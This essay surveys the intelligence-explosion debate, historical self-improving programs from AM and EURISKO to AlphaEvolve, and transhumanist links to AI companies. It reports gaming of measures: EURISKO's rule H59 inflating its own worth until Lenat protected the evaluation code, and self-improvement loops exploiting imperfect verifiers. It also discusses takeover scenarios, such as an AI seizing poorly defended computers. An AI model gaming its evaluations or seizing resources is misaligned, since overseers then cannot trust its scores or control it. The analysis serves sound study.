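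Hanson thought the most likely cause of a new mode was emulating human brains on computers, the subject of his 1994 article for *Extropy*. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and copying a worker would take far less time than raising and educating one. The cost of such workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, the economy might be doubling annually within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

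### Could one project pull ahead?

LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* uses "hard takeoff" to mean simply a fast one. In that sense, Hanson expected a fairly hard takeoff. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether a single machine could outgrow everyone else or the world economy would grow together.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how fast an intelligence explosion would be in 2008, on a blog they shared. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented impact and risk. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that one hand-written program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

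Hanson asked his readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest in it. UberTool has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter most industries at very low cost and "take over the world". Hanson asked what would convince anyone that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse most of them had seen. The team understood its tools years before anyone else did and used them to make better ones. But it had not become dramatically more productive, even at improving its own tools, when it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

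Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He argued that the important factor was how quickly a project's output became an input to the next round of work, and Engelbart's tools did not improve his engineers' brains. The distinction is reasonable, but it shifts the dispute to a kind of machine that nobody had built, so Engelbart's failure isn't evidence for either side.

More generally, Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect whether one competitor can leave the rest behind. A lead grows if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors can copy each other, use common standards or buy parts from one another. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but the gains from farming and industry spread more widely, mainly, he thought, because information had become "much leakier".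 In his work on growth, Hanson had also noted that parts of an economy, such as companies, often grow much faster than the whole but nearly always slow down once the size of the whole constrains them.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added to it. Engelbart could share the mouse with fellow scientists because they wanted much the same things, but AI projects with different goals would have less reason to share. An AI that took over poorly defended computers on the Internet could also keep other AIs from using them. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

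### The protected level

Yudkowsky's best argument came from the history of life. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than it is, but cats do not redesign natural selection. On rare occasions one of its products, such as sexual reproduction, did improve the process, and evolution then sped up. Human beings have built science on top of earlier science, but always with much the same brain. Yudkowsky called natural selection and the human brain protected levels, because the things they produce hardly change them.

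An AI able to rewrite its whole program would have no such level, so Yudkowsky thought past growth curves were the wrong guide. He expected the curve to stay flat if the machine was too weak to improve itself and to shoot upwards if it was strong enough. He considered it obvious that engineers who thought a million times faster would improve computers faster, and said he would be "downright indignant" if they did not.

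Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on a theory he had invented, with no record of successful use, when economists already had long-tested accounts of innovation. He also asked how to tell an improvement in the designer from an ordinary improvement. Farming and industry changed the rate of growth, but writing, which Yudkowsky counted among the deeper changes, apparently did not.

Yudkowsky replied that a trend is only as reliable as its causes, as he had already argued about forecasts of computing power. He asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue, and Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half. This was a large concession, because Hanson derived doubling times from the series.

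Hanson's better objection was that the argument about the protected level concerns the rate of growth and does not by itself imply that one project would get all of that growth. If ten companies had self-improving machines and copied each other's discoveries, all ten might improve rapidly together.

### Insights, content and brains

A lone project is more likely to win if intelligence depends on a few deep insights, because a small team might find them first. Hanson still believed it depended on many small ones, and thought most tools needed thousands of insights from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer.

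He was also sympathetic to the view that machines lacked knowledge more than clever design. The Cyc project had spent over twenty years entering common-sense facts into a database, mostly by hand, and he titled one of his posts in the debate "I Heart Cyc". He explained in IEEE Spectrum that Cyc might eventually contain enough knowledge to read on its own, and would then learn faster as its knowledge grew, but he thought this unlikely to happen soon.

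Yudkowsky thought that people overlook how much the brain contributes because it is always there. For example, the advice to test ideas by experiment is useful to a person, but a chimpanzee can't use it. He argued that a few small genetic differences in brain design did more for Einstein than any self-help book could do for an ordinary reader.

He cited human evolution as evidence against critics who said that each further step in intelligence might need exponentially more effort. Natural selection had worked on human ancestors at a roughly constant strength, yet getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting to *Homo erectus*. People also have only about four times the cortex of a chimpanzee, but they seem to get much more than four times the benefit.

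The comparison with chimpanzees gives Yudkowsky's argument only limited support. By his own account, human abilities accumulate because people pass on skills through language and writing. A person raised without that inheritance would have the same brain but build very little. The human advantage therefore depended on both a better brain and a large body of inherited knowledge, and the fossil record can't show how much each contributed. The comparison is also subject to a selection effect, which Yudkowsky later discussed himself, because observers exist only on planets where evolution didn't stall before producing them.

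### Chalmers's three premises

David Chalmers tried in 2010 to state the argument so carefully that a critic would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. In Chalmers's version:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
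3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. There will therefore be AI++ within centuries.

Every line includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them.

Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to copy a machine. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He thought the probability of human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat over one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it by 2040.

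The second premise relies on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because improving the act of conception does not produce more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Hanson's emulated workers could transform the economy without satisfying this premise, although Chalmers expected them to help find an extendible method.

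The third premise is Good's loop, and it depends on the proportionality thesis, that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers allowed that the thesis might fail because of diminishing returns, because intelligence has an upper limit, or because a more intelligent system is not always a better designer. But the thesis does not have to hold forever. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough.

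The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, a transhumanist think tank, that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define his three kinds of AI. The paper does define them, but only by comparison with human intelligence, so it still needs a way to measure intelligence. Chalmers avoided this problem by considering an ability G, such as programming. If having more of G makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with more of G, then G will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it. This argument is more precise, but someone who cares about wisdom or happiness still has to show that they rise with programming ability, which Chalmers himself thought far from obvious.

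Chalmers's argument leaves the speed almost entirely open, because "within decades" could describe either Hanson's future or a slow version of Yudkowsky's. Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the question of speed into one line:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

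Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further gain requires. If a laboratory triples its effort but each gain requires three times as much, it progresses no faster than before.

Suppose that an AI does all the design work on itself, that its effort equals its capability, and that both start at 1. Let recalcitrance start at 2, so that the AI at first improves at a rate of half its starting capability per year. The time it needs to become eight times as capable depends on what recalcitrance does next:

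- If it rises in proportion to capability, the rate never changes, and the AI needs 14 years.
- If it stays at 2, growth is exponential, and the AI needs a little over four years.
- If it falls in proportion as capability rises, the AI needs one year and nine months, and its capability becomes infinite after two years.

These are the cases p = 0, 1 and 2 of the basic growth model. Bostrom also highlighted the point when the system begins to contribute more optimisation power than everyone outside it. Before then, the pace depends mostly on human effort, so an observer could easily underestimate what comes later.

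The ratio of effort to recalcitrance is useful because it separates how much work goes into a problem from how hard the problem is, which people tend to confuse. A company may be putting in more effort while its problems get harder, and its visible progress shows only the combined result. But the ratio is close to a definition, since recalcitrance is whatever value makes the ratio match the observed progress. Forecasting from it requires an independent measure of recalcitrance, which was not yet possible for machines that design machines because there was nothing to measure.

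### Yudkowsky's list of curves

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it should be to improve a general AI. He did not expect to predict when an intelligence explosion would occur, but he wanted at least to find out whether returns on "cognitive reinvestment" were large enough to sustain one.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a few neutrons that arrive late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. A small return can therefore produce very fast growth if each round is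 short.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For example, if returns grow only with the logarithm of the work, 1,000 units of work yield about 6.91 units of improvement, and reinvesting that improvement raises the total only to about 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which he took to be roughly Hanson's view. In an explosion, k is well above 1 and an AI can improve itself by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

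History did not say which to expect. Yudkowsky's own evidence pointed in several directions:

| Process | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Exponentially more computing | Steady, linear gains in rating |
| Computer chips | Exponentially more research | Exponential gains, faster than the growth in spending |
| Human evolution | Roughly constant selection | Large gains in ability |
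| Science | Exponentially more papers | Arguably the same progress each year |

He concluded that no single law of growth covers all of these, so neither side could settle the matter by choosing its favourite example. He asked for models of the underlying causes. A model of progress in computer chess, for instance, would separate the contribution of faster computers from that of the engineers who improve the programs. He then wanted each side to write down the curve of returns it assumed and say which historical facts would refute it.

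This was a big change from 2008, when he had been surprised that Hanson wanted to compare his theory with growth data at all. He still argued for an explosion. If chip design got hard enough to stop machines from speeding up their own progress, he said, human engineers working at a constant speed should have improved chips only slowly, but they had improved them exponentially. The weak point in this argument is that the number of engineers also grew. Economists have since tried to measure how much of the progress came from the extra people.

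### Large models as a test

The large language models that followed GPT-3 in 2020 surprised both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson had expected brain emulation to come first, and Yudkowsky had expected a program written by hand. Companies instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of text.

The record so far supports Hanson's doubt that one project would pull ahead. Several companies in the United States and China have produced models of similar ability within months of each other, helped by published research, staff who change employers, and models that anyone can download. AI also became useful to millions of people long before it could replace its designers. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance to a jump from "nearly powerless" to overwhelmingly powerful, and such a jump is hard to imagine now that AI is already so much more capable. But information may spread less easily in future, since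 the leading companies publish much less about their methods than they did in 2020.

The evidence on whether insights or content matter more is mixed. Language models owe much of their ability to what people have written, which supports Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But they learned from that text with a fairly simple and general method, rather than from hand-entered facts like Cyc's, and the same method then worked for images and computer programs. This is closer to Yudkowsky's belief in general design. The many small engineering improvements since then look closer to Hanson's view.

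Progress has also been gradual, with each gain in performance requiring a large increase in computing. This resembles combustion more than explosion, but it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky because people were still choosing the research and designing the models. His claim was about what happens when the protected level disappears, and he expected nothing unusual before then. The steady progress of the 2020s also does not test Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which concerns what machines can design without people.

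Small gaps between AI companies might not stay small if progress sped up. If capability doubles every year, a company three months ahead of its rival has a lead of about 19%. If capability doubled every week, the same three months would make its systems about 8,000 times as capable as the rival's, unless the rival could copy its work within days.

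## Programs written to improve themselves

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Chalmers argued about hypothetical machines, but since the 1970s programmers had been writing programs that changed their own rules or code. None of these programs set off an intelligence explosion, and several of the programmers recorded in detail where their programs stopped improving.

### Rules that rewrite rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called AM (Automated Mathematician) for his 1976 doctorate. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. AM derived addition from the union of two sets, and multiplication from addition. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to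 divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat thought this happened because its heuristics suited sets but not arithmetic, and AM could not change them. He therefore began a second program, EURISKO, which stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so that a heuristic for modifying concepts could also modify heuristics, including itself.

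Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, described one such experiment:

1. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often succeeded.
2. EURISKO made a copy of H12 and replaced "and" with "or" in the test for whether the rule might be relevant.
3. The new version claimed to be relevant much more often, but it was useful no more often than before.
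4. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.
5. EURISKO followed each new rule only some of the time and recorded the results. One rule and a variant of another became permanent.

This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, since the program had improved its method of finding improvements. Lenat had also hoped that EURISKO would rewrite the code that determined what it did next, but he reported that this always produced bugs.

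### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's greatest success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a space fleet. A fleet can contain up to 100 ships, each with about 50 features to choose. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rulebooks, and EURISKO then simulated some 10,000 battles. After each battle, it compared the two fleets, proposed rules that would have favoured the winner, and designed new fleets to test those rules.

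Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships in four rounds of fire while destroying 19 of the enemy's 20. EURISKO won the tournament, although Lenat had never played the game. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. According to Johnson, they told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

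Lenat had a large part in these victories. After about every 12 hours of computing, he read the results, deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. He reported no comparison with a run in which he didn't intervene, so the tournaments are weak evidence about what the program could do by itself.

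The discoveries were also narrow. Under the Traveller rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that the program had mostly found loopholes that had little application to real navies. In mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and found 11 valuable new heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

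EURISKO gave each of its heuristic rules a worth of up to 1,000, and a new rule, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, so they could have altered any safeguard written in the same way. Lenat finally added a small amount of protected code that the rest of the system could not change. Yudkowsky later expected an intelligence explosion from an AI with no protected level, although EURISKO had needed one to stop rules from inflating their own worth.

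### Why the discoveries dried up

Lenat eventually found a second explanation for AM's decline. AM represented each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so small changes to the code tended to produce sensible mathematics. For example, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the definition of a set whose members are all sets and get another good concept. But as AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to code that long usually produced rubbish.

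Mechanical changes to heuristics seldom produced useful new ones at first, because many heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long. Lenat broke them up into many short entries, called slots, each with a specific purpose. As the average entry shrank from 60 lines to three, mechanical changes began to yield useful heuristics. EURISKO also invented new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

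In their 1984 paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concluded that the choice of representation was crucial to discovery, and asked "where the meaning really resides" in concepts like AM's. Their account implies that much of AM's apparent ability came from the people who designed LISP. It also describes diminishing returns within a single program. Each discovery made the next one harder to express, and only a better language could restore the success rate. EURISKO made some progress on that problem, but Lenat and his colleagues still did much of the work.

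Nobody tested this explanation properly. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

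### The Gödel machine

EURISKO kept a change if it seemed to work. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would make a change only after proving that it would help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* gives the mathematics, and *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) explains the design more simply:

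1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a utility function chosen by the user.
2. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its entire initial software and whatever is known about its surroundings.
3. A proof searcher uses these axioms to generate pairs, each consisting of a proof and a program that would rewrite the machine.
4. When a proof establishes that its rewrite would raise expected utility, the machine carries out the rewrite, even if that destroys the proof searcher.

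The comparison in the last step is stricter than it sounds. The machine has to prove that

expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing to search

A Gödel machine compares rewriting itself now with continuing to search, which includes the possibility of finding something better later. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected utility from 100 to 105, but searching for another month first would raise it to 108. The machine must then keep searching. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which states that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function. A program that accepts every small gain can get stuck with a design that no small change will improve. A Gödel machine avoids this because it must first rule out better alternatives.

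The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, and a proof about the world is only as reliable as the axioms it starts from. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. That is correct, but engineers usually try a change and measure the result instead of waiting for proof. A Gödel machine would have to pass up any improvement supported only by such measurements.

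The search could also take impossibly long. One method that Schmidhuber suggested, a version of Levin's universal search, tries all possible programs and gives a program of n bits about 1/2ⁿ of the time. A 100-bit program, about as long as 12 characters of text, would get about one step in every 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, its first step would come after about 40 trillion years. The method is optimal in how its running time grows with the difficulty of the problem, a standard that ignores constant factors, however large. Schmidhuber pointed out that the machine could reduce such factors by rewriting itself, but it would first have to find the required proof.

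### Testing instead of proving

Large language models offered a way round both difficulties. They have learned from enormous amounts of human code, so the changes they propose often make sense even in long programs, which AM's blind changes did not. And if most proposals are at least plausible, a system can afford to test them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Godel Machine*, applied this to coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, such as the instructions it receives and its tools for editing files. Their system works as follows:

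1. An archive starts with one simple agent.
2. The system picks an agent from the archive as a parent.
3. The parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.
5. The system picks another parent and repeats the process.

The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as good ones. A new editing tool might lower an agent's score at first but allow one of its descendants to do much better. A system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would lose that possibility.

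After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, scores rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions of the system without self-modification, or without the archive, did worse. The result without self-modification matters more for Good's argument, because it suggests that as agents got better at coding, they also got better at improving agents.

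The loop rewrote the software around the language model but never the model itself, which was the most important component. It also could not change how the system chose parents or maintained the archive. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to redesign all of this. Better tools can help a fixed model use more of its ability, but those gains probably shrink once the tools no longer limit it.

Later systems loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This is useful only if an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Chalmers had worried about the same gap, noting that a more intelligent system might not be a better designer. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents goes further and makes the procedure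 for modifying agents editable too.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs for problems that people set. A user supplies a description of the problem, a first program that may be quite naive, and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model then alters some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the process repeats.

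As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the difficulty is to avoid settling too early on one approach. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques for this. In island models, several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a promising short program does not have to compete with a longer one that currently scores higher.

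AlphaEvolve found a faster way to carry out a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve itself runs on. Google reported that this operation ran 23% faster and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve's contributions to Google's infrastructure as the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development.

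"Compounding" overstates the effect of a saving this small. The two percentages imply that the operation took up only about 5% of training time, so making it instantaneous would save no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 savings of 1%. The saving would compound in Good's sense only if faster training led to a better AlphaEvolve, which then found larger savings or found them sooner, and a single result is not enough to show that this happens.

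Writing a good evaluator is also hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting rewards to lead it to valid solutions. The method has spread easily, as Hanson would have expected. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a freely available system of the same kind and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

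### Substitutes for human judgement

By 2026 such research had become fashionable. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) searched a large online archive of scientific papers for "recursive self-improvement" and its variants and found 173 records, 55 of them from the first 17 days of October 2026. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on a wider range of methods. They argue that every loop of this kind rests on a claim that some signal can take the place of human judgement about what counts as better. They rank the available signals from most to least reliable:

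1. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, never accept a false improvement if they are correct.
2. Running the code against tests is reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. Learned judges, such as a second language model, make mistakes that the system under judgement can learn to exploit.
4. A model's confidence in its own answer is the cheapest signal and the easiest to fool.

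The more reliable signals cover fewer tasks. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement rely on the first two signals, though they call this a pattern in the literature and not a measured law. In one experiment they cite, language models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change from one round to the next fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again.

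The ranking helps to explain the results of two systems from 2026. A-Evolve-Training ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model, changing the data and the training recipe over four rounds lasting several weeks, without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. *Veritas* (2026) describes a program that writes verifiers for AI agents' work. In each of 32 rounds, a model or a researcher proposed a change to the program. A change was kept only if it improved results on tasks set aside for testing, and four were kept.

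People supplied a good deal in every case:

| System | What it improved | What stayed fixed | Test of success | Where the gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Mathematical concepts | Its heuristics | Rules written by Lenat | Under 10% good concepts after about 200 discoveries |
| EURISKO | Concepts, heuristics and kinds of slot | Protected code and, in practice, control code | Simulated battles and Lenat's own selection | Two tournament wins, but no powerful new rules for mathematics |
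| Darwin Gödel Machine | Software around a language model | The model and the selection process | Existing coding benchmarks | 50% on SWE-bench after 80 rounds |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a set problem | The problem and the evaluator | The user's evaluator | 1% off Gemini's training time |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training data and recipe | The objective and the range of permitted changes | A public leaderboard | Just below the best human entry |
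| Veritas | Software that writes verifiers | The rule for accepting changes | Official labels for the tasks | Four changes kept in 32 rounds |

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses a further problem with loops that rely on an imperfect test. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the test detects 80 of the errors. If training on corrected answers removes every error of the kinds the test can detect, 20 wrong answers remain. The model now gets a perfect score on the test, although 2% of its answers are wrong, and further rounds will not reduce that figure because the test cannot distinguish these answers from correct ones.

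One response is to let the test improve too. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another system in the survey, evolves its agents and their evaluators together. This could keep the test difficult as the agents get better, but the agents and evaluators could also evolve towards tests that are easy to pass. Lenat had met a simple form of this problem with H59 and dealt with it by preventing the program from changing part of the evaluation. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) would allow a loop to run without a person only if the system keeps the old version and somebody has measured how reliable the test is.

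A-Evolve-Training is a more encouraging example. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on the external target did not improve. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. Chen and colleagues consider this the first sign from a working system that a loop can stop being misled by its own measure. But the system did this by comparing that measure with an external one, which people had provided.

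Even a perfect test would not show whether the goal was worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a proposed line of research from noticing that a question is no longer worth asking. The first resembles testing, and machines may get better at it. The second is different because a loop can keep improving its score on the old question indefinitely. The researchers propose giving systems deliberately outdated objectives and recording whether the systems notice, but they know of no benchmark that does this.

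Chen and colleagues also suggest that mature self-improving systems may be less dramatic than Good expected. Such a system might keep adding tested procedures while the ability of its underlying model rises much more slowly. The published systems mostly fit this description. However, the leading AI companies build new models as well as new tools, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see only what those companies publish.

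## Transhumanist ideas in the AI companies, and their critics

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded after the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and some of their founders knew the participants. Critics see this connection as a reason to distrust the companies, and some also distrust the idea of an intelligence explosion because of it. The connection includes money and personal introductions, but part of it is little more than a shared vocabulary.

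### From the Singularity Summit to DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, a British game designer and neuroscientist, first mentioned DeepMind in public at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reports that he had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. He made his case at a party at Thiel's house. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), citing a New York Times report, says he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value in chess but different strengths. Thiel put up £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014, and its early investors made a 5,000% return.

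Thiel said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear, ahead of a robot uprising, was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline. Hassabis never explained why he wanted Thiel's backing in particular. He got money and an audience from the transhumanist movement, but there is little sign that he got his ideas from it. He had talked since 1997 of building a program to beat the best human Go player. While other speakers at the Summit discussed "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies", he proposed that engineers imitate the brain's general methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep.

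It probably had more influence on his co-founder Shane Legg. Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis was called *Machine Super Intelligence*, and that year he warned Yudkowsky that a cautious project would be overtaken. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, later invested in DeepMind. A commenter on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, apparently Tallinn himself, puts his fund's eventual stake at about 1%. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Google had hired Kurzweil in 2012.

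In a Twitter post of February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. He added that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted AI development to stop. But if Altman was even partly right, the people who did most to publicise the danger of AGI also helped to start the race to build it.

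### What the founders wrote

Altman's writings give the best evidence of influence. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, had recommended the same book in August 2014.

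Bostrom had argued for great caution, but in a May 2015 email to Musk, which emerged in later litigation, Altman, like Vinge, doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If nobody could, he thought it would be good for somebody other than Google to develop it first.

Altman also took up the idea of joining people with machines in his 2017 blog post *the merge*. He expected humans to become the first species to design its own descendants. Humans might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He preferred a merge because he thought two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict.

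Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of the movement, concludes in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* that people could join Altman's "one team" only by becoming digital beings. This goes further than Altman's post, in which he wrote that a merge might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. But Torres had reason to suspect that Altman hoped for more. In 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that Altman had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a company that wanted to preserve people's brains, through a procedure that would kill them, so that someone could later upload their minds.

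According to the blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), OpenAI led an investment in January 2026 in Merge Labs, Altman's own company for connecting brains to computers. His public language has become milder. The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 post with a recent statement promising tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He meant that AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code without help. He thought that robots able to build other robots were not far off. But he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and he thought the merge of humans and machines would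 be slow.

Altman's essay pictured progress as one smooth exponential, which looks vertical to someone facing forwards and flat to someone looking back. This is true at every point on an exponential curve. If capability doubles every year, people in 2015, 2025 and 2035 can all expect it to grow 1,024-fold in the next ten years, and none of those dates marks the start of a takeoff. The curve therefore has nothing like an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can get out. Altman was using an image like Vinge's for a future much closer to Kurzweil's. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that Altman had shared his thoughts but objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when Mowshowitz thought that by default it would not be.

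Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a future with much of what the Extropians had hoped for. Amodei thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and that people might live to about 150. In a footnote he called mind uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but too difficult to achieve in that period. He rejected the idea of a singularity within days or seconds, because experiments take time and human institutions change slowly. In 1998 More had made almost the same points, but this doesn't show that Amodei had read him, since anyone familiar with slow laboratory experiments could reach them independently.

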